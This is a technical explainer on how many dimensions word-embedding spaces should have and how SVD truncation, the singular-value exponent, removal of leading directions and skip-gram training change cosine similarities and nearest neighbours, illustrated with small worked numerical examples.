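# How many dimensions a space of word meanings should have, and whether similar words stay close when the number changes

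## Word vectors, their dimensions and how closeness is measured

A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program computes the numbers from a large collection of text, called a corpus, and words with similar uses end up with similar lists. People who build search or question-answering systems use the closeness of two lists to estimate how close the words are in meaning. The length of the list is its number of dimensions. A person chooses this number or writes a procedure to choose it, and the choice can change which words are neighbours.

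*Vector Semantics and Embeddings*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2024), traces the idea of a word as a point in space to 1957, when Charles Osgood and colleagues described the emotional colouring of words on three scales: how pleasant the thing is, how intense, and how much control it exerts. On these scales, *heartbreak* is the point (2.45, 5.65, 3.58). Unlike these three scales, the dimensions of a space learned from text usually have no names, and whoever builds the space chooses how many to use.

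A word vector in this sense is one fixed list of numbers, the same in every sentence where the word appears. Later models such as BERT compute a new vector for each occurrence, so the *bank* of a river and the *bank* that takes a deposit get different vectors (an example from Rettenmeier, 2020, *Word Embeddings*). Fixed vectors are still in use. Typical language models store a table of them as their first layer, and the August 2026 release of the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) has a core chapter on embeddings.

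### From counts to closeness

Word vectors are based on the distributional hypothesis, which is that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists such as Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth formulated it in the 1950s. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with *ongchoi* (water spinach), a word most English readers do not know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, that it goes well over rice, and that its leaves come with salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy green, because *spinach* and *chard* appear in similar contexts. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, points out that the hypothesis does not specify which properties of a word's distribution matter or in what sense the resulting patterns convey meaning.

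To apply the hypothesis, a program counts how often each word appears in each context. It stores the counts in a co-occurrence table, with a row for each word and a column for each context. Here, a context is another word within a few places of the word being counted. The counts below are invented.

| | garlic | leaves | road | the | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spinach | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
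| chard | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| asphalt | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
| total | 8 | 8 | 9 | 25 | 50 |

Raw counts are a poor guide, because *the* appears next to everything. The usual remedy is to weight each cell by pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than chance predicts:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ]

Of the 50 co-occurrences in the table, 6 pair *spinach* with *garlic*, a share of 0.12. *Spinach* accounts for 20 of the 50 and *garlic* for 8, so chance would give the pair a share of 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.064. The ratio of the two shares is 1.875, and its base-2 logarithm, the PMI, is 0.907. *Spinach* and *the* have a share of 0.2, as chance predicts, so their PMI is zero and the uninformative column for *the* no longer contributes. Pairs that co-occur less often than chance predicts, such as *asphalt* and *leaves*, have a negative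 PMI, and pairs that never co-occur have no finite value. Most practitioners replace both with zero and call the result positive PMI, or PPMI. The row for *spinach* is then (0.907, 0.322, 0, 0), the row for *chard* (0.322, 0.907, 0, 0), and the row for *asphalt* (0, 0, 1.322, 0).

PMI tends to overrate rare words. *From Frequency to Meaning* (Turney and Pantel, 2010), a survey of vector space models, shows that if two words occur only with each other, their PMI equals log(1/p), where p is the probability of either word, so the score rises as the words get rarer. Two words that appear together once by chance can therefore score higher than a well-attested pair, and several correction factors exist to reduce this bias.

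The standard measure of closeness between two rows is the cosine of the angle between them. A program multiplies the rows number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For *spinach* and *chard* the sum is 2 × 0.907 × 0.322 = 0.584, the product of the lengths is 0.926, and the cosine is 0.63. For *spinach* and *asphalt* the cosine is 0, which means the vectors are at right angles. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Dividing by length matters because a frequent word has a long vector and a rare word has a short one, even if the two are synonyms. Turney and Pantel cite a 2007 comparison by Bullinaria and Levy in which the cosine did best overall among six measures on four word-similarity tasks.

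The same calculation on the raw counts gives 0.97 for *spinach* and *chard* and 0.63 for *spinach* and *asphalt*. In the other space, 0.63 was the cosine for *spinach* and *chard*. The order of the pairs is the same in both spaces. A cosine means rather little without the space it came from, so much of the work on comparing spaces uses rankings of neighbours instead.

### Three meanings of "dimension"

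The table above has four dimensions, one for each context. A real table often has one for each word in the vocabulary, generally tens of thousands, and nearly all its cells are zero.

People usually shorten the rows of a table that size before measuring similarity. One method is singular value decomposition (SVD), which factorises the table into independent directions ordered by how much of the table each accounts for. The builder keeps the first k. Another option is to skip the table and train vectors with a chosen number of entries, d, as the skip-gram method of the word2vec program does by predicting the words around a word. The 300 in "300-dimensional embeddings" is this k or d. From here on, "number of dimensions" also means k or d, the number of entries in the vectors compared by cosine.

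The remaining meaning of "dimension" is intrinsic dimension, which *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) defines as the smallest number of dimensions that can represent the data's underlying structure without significant loss of information. An example, much like the illustration in *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025), is a circle drawn on a tilted sheet of paper in a room. Each point on the circle has three coordinates in the room, but only two if the axes lie along the sheet. The circle's intrinsic dimension is one, because a single number is enough to fix a position along it.

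Word vectors have a low estimated intrinsic dimension. Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025), in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, estimated it for three widely used sets of 300-dimensional vectors. Their method uses how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. On a flat sheet the number grows with the square of the distance, in a solid with the cube, and so on. They computed a local dimension for each word from the ratios of the distances to its five nearest neighbours, then averaged over the vocabulary. The estimates were 24.75 for word2vec, 24.77 for GloVe (a method that fits vectors to co-occurrence counts) and 13.19 for fastText (a skip-gram variant that builds words from fragments of their spelling).

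These figures are rough estimates. As a control, Kataiwa and colleagues ran the same estimator on 100,000 random points that fill all 300 dimensions by construction, and it returned 130.3. The estimator therefore gives figures that are much too low when the true number is high, so it is safer to conclude only that word vectors vary in far fewer ways than random points do. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports a similar problem with a different method, which takes a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counts the directions needed to cover 95% of their variance. The absolute figures changed with the settings, but tokens with lower figures still tended to have more coherent sets of neighbours.

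The intrinsic dimension may also depend on whether it is measured locally or across the whole space. Karlgren, Holst and Sahlgren (2008), in *Filaments of Meaning in Word Space*, argued that the interesting relations between words are in the local structure of the space, which has a substantially different dimensionality from the space as a whole. Word vectors with an intrinsic dimension of 25 may still need many more than 25 dimensions, because a curved surface can need more dimensions to hold it than it has itself. A circle, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of one but cannot be laid out on a straight line without being cut.

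### How the number changes

Results about "changing the number of dimensions" come from different operations, and they need not agree.

Truncation, which keeps only some of the coordinates of finished vectors, takes the least computation. It suits SVD vectors because their directions already come in order of importance. *A Language and Its Dimensions* (2023) points out that SVD vectors can be built once at a large size and cut down as needed, whereas neural methods require a separate training run for each size. Truncating skip-gram vectors is more dubious. Rettenmeier shows that rotating an entire embedding space changes nearly every coordinate but leaves every cosine the same. Ordinary training doesn't order the coordinates by importance, so keeping only the first 100 of 300 discards an arbitrary part of the vector. One solution is to use principal component analysis to rotate the space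 so that the leading coordinates carry most of the variation, and then truncate.

Retraining a model with a different number of dimensions starts from new random numbers and produces a new arrangement of the words, not a shortened copy of the old vectors. Any difference between a 100-dimensional and a 300-dimensional model therefore mixes the effect of length with the effect of a second run. In *Predicting Word Embeddings Variability*, Pierrejean and Tanguy (2018) trained word2vec five times with identical settings on each of three corpora of about 100 million words. Between any two runs, 16 to 18% of a word's 25 nearest neighbours changed on average. A study that doesn't measure this variation between runs will overstate the effect of the number of dimensions.

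The remaining operation is random projection, in which each new coordinate is a randomly weighted sum of all the old ones. The weights require no training and don't depend on the corpus, so what the projection preserves depends on geometry and chance rather than on language.

### Neighbour overlap

Vectors of length 100 and 300 do not admit direct comparison, since there is no angle between lists of different lengths. Researchers compare neighbour lists instead. For a word w, they take its n closest words by cosine in space A and again in space B, and compute

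overlap(w) = (number of words on both lists) / n

and then average over the vocabulary. The value is 1 if the lists hold the same words and 0 if they share none. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, call it stability and use ten neighbours. The formula does not depend on why the spaces differ; *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) applies it to runs that differ in one or several parameters, and the number of dimensions can be one of them.

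Rettenmeier compares two word2vec runs on the English Wikipedia. In the first run, the ten closest words to *momentum* were *inertia*, *kinetic*, *momenta*, *energy*, *centripetal*, *mass-energy*, *vorticity*, *gravitational*, *angular* and *relativistic*. Eight of them were also in the top ten of the second run, an overlap of 0.8. *Angular* had slipped to eleventh place and *relativistic* to sixteenth, but neither had moved far. The cosine of *relativistic* with *momentum* went from 0.572 to 0.564, and repeated runs produce changes of about that size (the cosine of *cat* and *dog* varied between 0.678 and 0.684 over the four runs that Rettenmeier prints). The two words dropped out of the top ten because many words had nearly the same cosine with *momentum*. A low overlap can therefore mean either that a word's similarities to other words have changed or that many words were about equally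 close to it from the start.

Overlap is much lower in small corpora. Wendlandt and colleagues trained three word2vec models on about 28,000 sentences of arts coverage from the *New York Times*, and each pair of models shared on average four of the ten nearest neighbours of *international*. The number of neighbours compared, n, also affects which words rank as most stable. When Rettenmeier ranked 1,000 words by overlap at ten neighbours and again at fifty, the two rankings correlated at 0.89 for word2vec but only 0.72 for fastText. Some papers report the share of neighbours lost, and others divide the number shared by the number of distinct words on the two lists together, which turns the 0.8 for *momentum* into 0.67. Figures from different papers therefore need converting to the same measure before they can be compared.

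### The standard tests

Overlap measures whether two spaces match but not how good they are, which researchers judge with a handful of tests built from human answers.

The TOEFL synonym test uses multiple-choice questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. For each question, the program picks the option whose vector has the highest cosine with the given word's vector. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and the average human score is 64.5%, according to Turney and Pantel.

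WordSim-353 consists of 353 word pairs with human ratings. The score for a set of word vectors is a rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of the pairs by cosine matches their order by rating. *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that the WordSim-353 instructions to raters did not clearly separate similarity from relatedness. *Coffee* and *cup* are related because people encounter them together, but a cup is not similar to coffee.

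SimLex-999 contains 999 word pairs rated from 0 to 10 for similarity rather than relatedness. *Vanish* and *disappear* score 9.8, *muscle* and *bone* 3.65, and *hole* and *agreement* 0.3. Lists of a word's nearest neighbours also differ in this way. *Embedding Word Similarity with Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reports that the nearest words to *teacher* included *student* and *college* in spaces learned from one language, but *professor* and *instructor* in vectors from a translation system.

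Analogy tests use questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" The simplest method subtracts the vector of *man* from that of *king*, adds that of *woman*, and answers with the word whose vector is nearest to the result. The best-known set, from Google, has 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) still uses similarity and analogy tests to compare older vectors with those from large language models.

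All of these scores are noisy, and published comparisons often don't report the noise. Rettenmeier trained fastText 128 times on the same Wikipedia text with the documents in a different order each time. The English analogy score stayed between 73.7 and 74.8%, but the Finnish one ranged from 38.6 to 47.4%. A gap of a few points between two settings, each run once on a small corpus, may be due to chance.

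A good test score is also weak evidence about a word's neighbours. Pierrejean and Tanguy (2018), in *Towards Qualitative Word Embeddings Evaluation*, trained a 100-dimensional skip-gram model on the written part of the British National Corpus, about 90 million words, and then changed one setting at a time. Their 600-dimensional model scored very close to the original on both WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, but on average over 40% of a word's 25 nearest neighbours differed from those in the original, compared with 17% when they retrained with the same settings. Across all 19 altered models, they found no significant correlation between the change in neighbours and the score on either test, though with so few models they could have detected only a fairly strong one.

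WordSim-353 samples 353 of the roughly 376 million pairs formed by the 27,437 words in the comparison. Its score depends on ranking clearly similar pairs, like *vanish* and *disappear*, above clearly dissimilar ones, like *hole* and *agreement*. Neighbour lists depend on small differences among dozens of words that are all close, and these can change a great deal while the broad order, and so the score, stays about the same.

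Anyone who builds a word space, or uses one to measure how similar words are, has to ask how many dimensions it should have and how changing that number affects the closeness of particular words.

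## What happens to word pairs when a co-occurrence table is reduced

Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990) applied SVD to text search in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*. Their table had a row for each term and a column for each document, and they reduced it to about 100 dimensions to better detect relevant documents. The method, latent semantic analysis (LSA), later also became a model of word meaning.

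Reduction changes the cosine of almost every pair of words. The vectors of two words that share no context can end up pointing in the same direction, and a word's nearest neighbour can change. Small invented tables can show both effects.

### Factorising the table

SVD rewrites a co-occurrence table X as a product of three tables:

X = U Σ Vᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in the space of contexts, or a weighted mixture of contexts. The first is the direction along which the rows of X have the largest sum of squared coordinates. The second has the largest sum among all directions at right angles to the first, and so on until the directions account for the whole table. Σ holds the singular values on its diagonal, largest first, and each one is the square root of the sum of squares along its direction. U holds the words' coordinates divided by the singular values, so UΣ gives the coordinates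 themselves.

The PPMI table for *spinach*, *chard* and *asphalt* in the previous section is simple enough to factorise by hand. Its directions are *road* alone, an equal mixture of *garlic* and *leaves*, and the difference between *garlic* and *leaves*. The words have these coordinates:

| | road | garlic + leaves | garlic − leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| spinach | 0 | 0.869 | 0.414 |
| chard | 0 | 0.869 | −0.414 |
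| asphalt | 1.322 | 0 | 0 |
| singular value | 1.322 | 1.229 | 0.585 |

Reducing the table to k dimensions means keeping the first k columns of U and V and the k largest singular values. The word vectors are the rows of U_k Σ_k^α, where α is the weighting exponent. With α = 1, each word's vector consists of its first k coordinates in UΣ.

Reducing the table to k = 2 removes the direction that distinguished *spinach*, which occurs more with *garlic*, from *chard*, which occurs more with *leaves*. The two words then have the same vector, so their cosine rises from 0.63 to 1. At k = 1 only *road* remains, and both vegetables become rows of zeros, so their cosine with any word is undefined.

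Multiplying the shortened factors gives U_k Σ_k V_kᵀ, a table of the original size whose rows vary in only k directions (a table of rank k). Of all tables of rank k, it is the closest to the original in squared error summed over every cell. *Large-scale latent semantic analysis* credits this result to a 1936 theorem by Eckart and Young. The error equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. At k = 2, the four cells that pair the vegetables with *garlic* and *leaves* all become 0.614, the average of 0.907 and 0.322. Their squared errors add up to 0.342, which is 0.585 squared.

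The theorem concerns the total error over the whole table, so it doesn't guarantee that any one word keeps its neighbours. A direction ranks high if many words have sizeable coordinates along it or a few words have very large ones, so the words of a small topic can lose most of their coordinates while the total error stays low. In *Iterative Residual Rescaling*, Ando and Lee (2001) analysed this problem for documents and found a precise relationship between how well LSA performs and how evenly the documents are spread over topics.

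### Words that never occur together

Suppose *gears* occurs only in passage A, *brakes* only in passage B, and *car* in both. Their rows in the table are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). *Gears* and *brakes* share no passage, so their cosine is 0. The two directions of the SVD are the sum and the difference of the passages, with singular values 1.732 and 1. On the first direction, the words have coordinates 0.707, 0.707 and 1.414. Keeping only this direction (k = 1) makes all three words point the same way, so the cosine between *gears* and *brakes* becomes 1.

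This effect is indirect association. *Car* links *gears* and *brakes*, because without its row the two singular values would be equal and there would be no reason to keep one direction rather than another. Even a very weak link is enough, since truncation drops the smaller singular value however close the two are. If the row for *car* were (0.01, 0.01), the singular values would be 1.0001 and 1, and the cosine of *gears* and *brakes* at k = 1 would still be 1.

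Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, work through a larger example using the titles of nine technical memoranda, five on human-computer interaction and four on the mathematics of graphs. The table covers the twelve content words that occur in at least two titles. *Human* and *user* never occur in the same title, but both occur in titles with *system*. Landauer and Dumais measure closeness by correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1. In the original table, *human* has a correlation of −0.38 with *user* and −0.29 with *minors*, a term from graph theory, so it is slightly closer to *minors*. After reduction to two dimensions, its correlation is 0.94 with *user* and −0.83 with *minors*.

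The reduced table also has nonzero entries for words in titles where they do not occur. *Trees* does not occur in the title "Graph minors: A survey", but its cell there rises from 0 to 0.66 because *trees* occurs in other titles with the same vocabulary. *Survey*, which does occur in that title, falls from 1 to 0.42. Landauer and Dumais describe the example as tiny and selected. It has two topics and they kept two dimensions, so one would hope for a clean separation of the topics. That result is weak evidence about a vocabulary with thousands of topics.

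"A Solution to Plato's Problem" uses a table of 60,768 words by 30,473 samples of encyclopedia text for its main study and usually keeps about 300 dimensions. Changing any one cell of such a table can change every coordinate of every reduced word vector. How close two words are in the reduced space therefore depends on the whole corpus, and adding text that contains neither word can alter it.

Some of the pairs that end up close have opposite meanings. *Learning Human-like Knowledge by Singular Value Decomposition*, by Landauer, Laham and Foltz, reports average cosines in an LSA space of 0.17 for synonyms and 0.18 for antonyms, both taken from a dictionary, against 0.01 for unrelated pairs. *Hot* and *cold* appear in much the same passages, and SVD does not distinguish words that share contexts because their meanings are similar from words that share them because their meanings contrast.

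### When fewer dimensions give better estimates

Landauer and Dumais justify reduction with a story about three houses. Jack looks down from a hill, estimates the distances between houses A, B and C, and phones them to Jill. His estimates are 5 units from A to B, 5 from A to C, and 8 from B to C. Jill draws them as a triangle. Jack then mentions that all three houses are on the same straight, flat road. On a straight road the longest distance must equal the sum of the other two, so his estimates contain errors, and Jill revises them to 4.5, 4.5 and 9.

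Jill's estimates improve because each distance now constrains the others. Landauer and Dumais conjecture that estimates of word meaning can improve in the same way. How often two words occur together is a noisy estimate of how close they are in meaning, and for most pairs the count is zero. If meanings have a certain number of dimensions, fitting all the estimates at once into a space of that size should correct many of the errors, including those for pairs that never occur together.

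Landauer and Dumais also point out that if the road had been curved or hilly, forcing the houses onto a straight line would have distorted distances that were already correct. The argument for reduction therefore depends on choosing the true number of dimensions, or one close to it. In their example, Jack tells Jill the number. Landauer and Dumais had nobody to tell them the number for word meanings, so they tried many values and looked for the best score on a synonym test. Scores peaked at around 300 dimensions.

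SVD also changes the distances differently from Jill, who stretches the longest one and shrinks the other two. With α = 1, SVD projects the points onto the directions it keeps, and a projection can never lengthen a distance. Projecting Jill's triangle onto its long side gives distances of 4, 4 and 8, which fit a straight road but leave the 8 uncorrected. The house example is a good argument that limiting the number of dimensions can provide information, but a weaker argument for using truncated SVD to do it.

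### A nearest neighbour that changes

Eight words and three contexts give an exact example of the converse case. Four words have rows (4, ±2, ±1) and the other four have rows (4, ±1, ±1), with one word in each group for each combination of signs. The negative entries could be PMI values that have not been replaced with zero. Because the signs balance, the three columns are at right angles. They also run from longest to shortest, so the rows are already SVD coordinates and reducing the table means deleting columns from the right.

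Take the word A = (4, 2, 1) and compare it with B = (4, 1, 1) and C = (4, 2, −1).

| dimensions kept | cosine of A and B | cosine of A and C |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.977 | 0.905 |
| 2 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the full table, A's nearest neighbour is B. At k = 2 it is C, which now has exactly the same vector as A. The cosine of A and B hardly changes between k = 3 and k = 2, so B is no longer nearest because the cosine of A and C has risen above it. At k = 1 every pair of words has a cosine of 1, so no word has a nearest neighbour.

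The same thing happens to all eight words, so the neighbour overlap between the three-dimensional and two-dimensional spaces, counting one neighbour per word, is zero. Yet the squared error of the reduction is small. The squares of all the entries add up to 156, and the three columns contribute 128, 20 and 8, so dropping the third column loses about 5% of the total.

This example is constructed, and real tables are unlikely to be so tidy. But it shows that a small squared error doesn't guarantee that neighbours are preserved, because a direction that contributes little to the table as a whole can determine the order of a word's closest neighbours.

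### The weighting exponent

The number of dimensions is only one of two choices in U_k Σ_k^α. The exponent α determines how much each kept direction counts towards the cosine. With α = 1 and all dimensions kept, the original cosines return. *Similarity of Semantic Relations* gives the derivation: since the columns of V are at right angles and have length 1, VᵀV is the identity, and so

XXᵀ = UΣVᵀ(UΣVᵀ)ᵀ = UΣ(UΣ)ᵀ

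The left side contains the inner products between the rows of the original table, and the right side contains those between the rows of UΣ. If the inner products are equal, so are the cosines.

With α = 0, every kept direction counts equally. If all dimensions are kept and the rows of the table are independent (no row is a weighted sum of the others), U is a square table whose rows are at right angles, and every pair of different words has a cosine of 0. Between these two settings, the cosine of *spinach* and *chard* in the three-word table, with all three dimensions kept, varies as follows:

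| α | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cosine | −0.63 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

Changing the exponent on the singular values can make the words for two vegetables appear to be near-synonyms, unrelated or near-opposites, even with the same corpus and number of dimensions. A high exponent emphasises the direction the words have in common, and a low one emphasises the direction in which they differ. *Domain and Function* (2013), which builds separate spaces for the subject area and the function of words, treats the exponent as a control on how sharp the similarity measure is.

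At α = 0, truncation keeps the word vectors from all being at right angles to each other, because more than k vectors cannot all be at right angles in k dimensions. It also makes the result depend heavily on k. In the eight-word table, the cosine of A and C with all three dimensions is 0.905 at α = 1 and 0.444 at α = 0, and removing the third dimension raises it to 1 in both cases. A lower exponent gives small directions more weight, so removing one changes the cosine more.

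*Improving information retrieval through correspondence analysis instead of latent semantic analysis* (Qi et al., 2023) gives a small example of LSA with five dimensions, in which the first dimension's share of the sum of squared coordinates falls quickly as α decreases. The share is 85.5% at α = 1, 62.3% at α = 0.5, 20% at α = 0, where all five dimensions have equal shares, and 1.7% at α = −0.5.

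The fitted table can't be used to choose α, because it is U_k Σ_k V_kᵀ whenever the word vectors are scaled by the singular values to the power α and the context vectors by the singular values to the power 1 − α. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied this freedom in recommender systems, where the rows are users and the columns are items such as films. For one common training objective, they proved that rescaling the dimensions of the finished vectors doesn't affect the model's predictions. At full size, one choice of scale gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0, as in the α = 0 case. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three reasonable rescalings of the fitted 50-dimensional vectors gave very different similarities between items.

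A second objective, which penalises the size of the two sets of vectors separately, determines the cosines uniquely. Its solutions differ only by rotation, which does not change cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best match for similarity in meaning. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that the problem is applying the cosine to vectors whose training did not constrain their angles, and proves that the ambiguity disappears if the vectors must have length 1. This answers the objection for models trained with that constraint, but an SVD of a co-occurrence table has none, so its builder still has to choose α.

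*Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (Qi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2024) gives 0 and 0.5 as common choices for the exponent on the singular values. An exponent of 0.5 is appealing because it treats words and contexts alike. The paper compares several SVD-based methods with newer ones, and its best variants, which take roots of the counts before the SVD, were competitive with BERT on word similarity. *Learning Meta Word Embeddings by Unsupervised Weighted Concatenation of Source Embeddings* (2022) concludes that the best exponent has to be found separately for each embedding method.

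The effect of emphasizing some dimensions over others also depends on how the vectors are used. Qi et al. report that in John Caron's 2001 experiments, emphasizing the leading dimensions often improved document search but could make matching questions with answers worse. Work on word vectors has mostly reduced the emphasis on the leading dimensions instead.

How strongly to rescale the directions is still an open question for the vectors in current search systems. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2026) describe the two extremes as principal component analysis, which leaves the dominant directions dominant, and whitening, which weights all directions equally and so amplifies noise in the weak ones. They found that the best strength of rescaling between the two varies from case to case.

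### Removing the leading directions

Truncating an SVD discards the last directions. In *Extracting Semantic Representations from Word Co-occurrence Statistics*, Bullinaria and Levy (2012) tested removing the first ones instead. They counted the words immediately to the left and right of each target word in about two billion words from UK websites, and built a PPMI table of 50,548 words by 50,509 contexts. They then compared ordinary SVD vectors with two alternatives, one with an exponent of 0.25 on the singular values and one without the first 100 directions.

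Bullinaria and Levy used four tests. One was the TOEFL synonym test, and another checked whether a word was closer to a related word (*king* to *queen*) than to randomly chosen ones. The other two tested whether words fell into the right categories, such as cities, insects or tools. Both alternatives improved on ordinary SVD in all four tests, by similar amounts. To check that this was not due to chance, they divided the corpus into twelve parts and repeated the work on each. Both methods beat the unreduced table significantly on every test. The best exponent was never above 0.6, and the best number of leading directions to remove was never below 20, though the exact values varied with the test and the corpus.

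Their explanation is that the leading directions carry a lot of variation that has little to do with word meaning. The contexts that contributed most to the first direction were *ed*, *thomas*, *james*, *dr*, *john* and *mr*. This direction accounts for most of the table, but it seems to reflect largely whether a word occurs next to people's names, which helps little in deciding whether *concept* is close to *thought*. The later directions were harder to interpret.

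Bullinaria and Levy also tested whether function words such as *the* and *of*, or the messiness of a web corpus, could explain the results. The pattern was much the same after they removed function words from the corpus, and the gains also appeared with the British National Corpus, a carefully compiled collection. With that corpus, the score on one of the category tests rose from 78.87% for the unreduced table to 83.96% with a lower exponent and 83.39% with leading directions removed.

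Bullinaria and Levy also took 5,000-dimensional vectors that had a perfect TOEFL score, added strong random noise in 100 directions and ran SVD again. The noise ended up in the leading directions, and either removing these or lowering the exponent to about 0 restored most of the score. This shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but the noise was artificial, and Bullinaria and Levy could not establish what most of the directions removed from the real vectors represent. The first 100 directions of the real vectors also did reasonably well alone on all four tests, so they contain at least some information about meaning.

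The eight-word table helps to explain how removing the largest direction can do so little harm. All eight words have a first coordinate of 4, which raises every cosine but doesn't help tell the words apart. The cosines of A with the other words range from 0.52 to 0.98 with all three columns and from −1 to 0.95 without the first, and A's nearest neighbour is B in both cases. Removing the first column, which accounts for 82% of the squared total, changes no word's nearest neighbour, while removing the column that accounts for 5% changes all of them.

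Trained word vectors also have a common component of this kind. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that in several sets of vectors, including word2vec and GloVe, the average vector was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical one. After they subtracted this average, a few directions still dominated, and a word's coordinates on the top two were visibly related to its frequency. A cosine is a sum with one term for each direction (*Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation*, 2018), so a direction that encodes frequency makes two common words look more alike, whatever they mean.

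Mu and Viswanath's remedy is to subtract the average vector and then remove about one direction for every hundred dimensions. For 300-dimensional vectors, they removed three directions from word2vec and two from GloVe. Across seven sets of word pairs, agreement between the cosines and human ratings improved in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The correlation fell only for GloVe on a set of 65 pairs, from 0.770 to 0.744. On SimLex-999 it rose from 0.408 to 0.450 for GloVe and from 0.442 to 0.451 for word2vec. Most of the word2vec gains were about 0.01 or less, so the benefit depends a good deal on which vectors are used. The change in the number of dimensions, from 300 to 297 or 298, does not reliably predict how much the cosines change.

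The case for removing directions weakens when the vectors are used for something other than rating similarity. Raunak, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, rotated three sets of 300-dimensional vectors to order their directions by variance, and looked for information about syntax. They reduced GloVe to one direction at a time, averaged the resulting numbers over the words of a sentence, and trained a classifier to predict either the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree or its main constituents. Accuracy showed no trend from the first direction to the last, and on both tasks the best single direction was among the 100 with the least variance.

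Variance did make some difference on nine sentence classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable. The 100 directions with the most variance beat the 100 with the least in 25 of 27 comparisons. The margins were often small, even though the top 100 accounted for 53% to 75% of the variance and the bottom 100 for 9% to 15%.

Raunak and colleagues then applied Mu and Viswanath's procedure, removing the five leading directions. This had almost no effect on the sentence tasks, where the original vectors did better in 14 of 27 comparisons, mostly by fractions of a percentage point. Removing directions had a clearer effect on machine translation. They started translation systems from fastText vectors for Azerbaijani, Belarusian and Galician and scored the English output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Scores fell for all three languages and kept falling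 with almost every further direction removed. For Galician, the score fell from 15.91 with the original vectors to 14.81 without the first direction and 13.24 without the first four.

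## How neural training depends on the number of dimensions

SVD shortens the rows of an existing table, but skip-gram adjusts vectors of a preset length d as it works through the text, so changing d means retraining the whole model.

### The skip-gram objective

The usual version is skip-gram with negative sampling. Each word has a vector w and each context has a separate vector c, both with d entries. The program converts their inner product into an estimated probability that the pair comes from the corpus:

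P(real pair) = σ(w·c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

For every pair in the text, the program draws s contexts at random, called negative samples. It then adjusts the vectors to raise the probability of the real pair and lower that of the random pairs.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, collected all the terms of this objective that involve one word and one context. If the two occur together A times and chance predicts B times, then with x = w·c the terms are

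A log σ(x) + sB log σ(−x)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the sum is highest at

x = log(A / sB) = PMI − log s

*Spinach* and *garlic* occurred together 6 times in the invented counts, compared with 3.2 expected by chance. With one negative sample, the best inner product is the natural logarithm of 6/3.2, or 0.629, which gives the pair a probability of 0.65. With five negative samples, the best inner product is −0.98. If there are enough dimensions for every inner product to reach its best value, skip-gram reproduces the PMI table, shifted down by a constant.

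*InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out that the proof assumes at least as many dimensions as there are words or contexts, although later work relaxes this. Also, the best value for pairs that never occur together is minus infinity, which no finite vectors can reach.

Even a perfect fit would not determine how close two words are, because the objective contains only products of a word vector with a context vector. Stretching a dimension of the word vectors and shrinking the same dimension of the context vectors by the same factor keeps these products but changes the cosines between words, as changing the weighting exponent does in SVD. Levy and Goldberg observed that skip-gram training treats the two sets of vectors symmetrically, so they gave their SVD vectors an exponent of 0.5 to match. This worked much better than an exponent of 1, though they had no theoretical explanation for it.

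### Too few dimensions

With a few hundred dimensions and tens of thousands of words, most inner products can't reach their best values. The four cells for *spinach*, *chard*, *garlic* and *leaves* are a small example. Two dimensions are enough to fit them exactly, but one is not. In one dimension each vector is a single number, so the ratio of a word's product with *garlic* to its product with *leaves* has to be the same for *spinach* and *chard*. The best ratio is 2.8 for *spinach* and 0.35 for *chard*.

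| | best value | skip-gram, d = 1 | SVD, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| spinach, garlic | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| spinach, leaves | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| chard, garlic | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| chard, leaves | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

SVD weights all four errors equally, so its solution is the average. Skip-gram's solution is closer to the values for *spinach*, which occurs twice as often, so *chard* has a stronger association with *garlic* than with *leaves*, the reverse of its own counts. This happens because A and B multiply the two terms of the objective. Multiplying both A and B by a hundred leaves a pair's best value unchanged, but the same deviation from that value then worsens the objective a hundred times as much.

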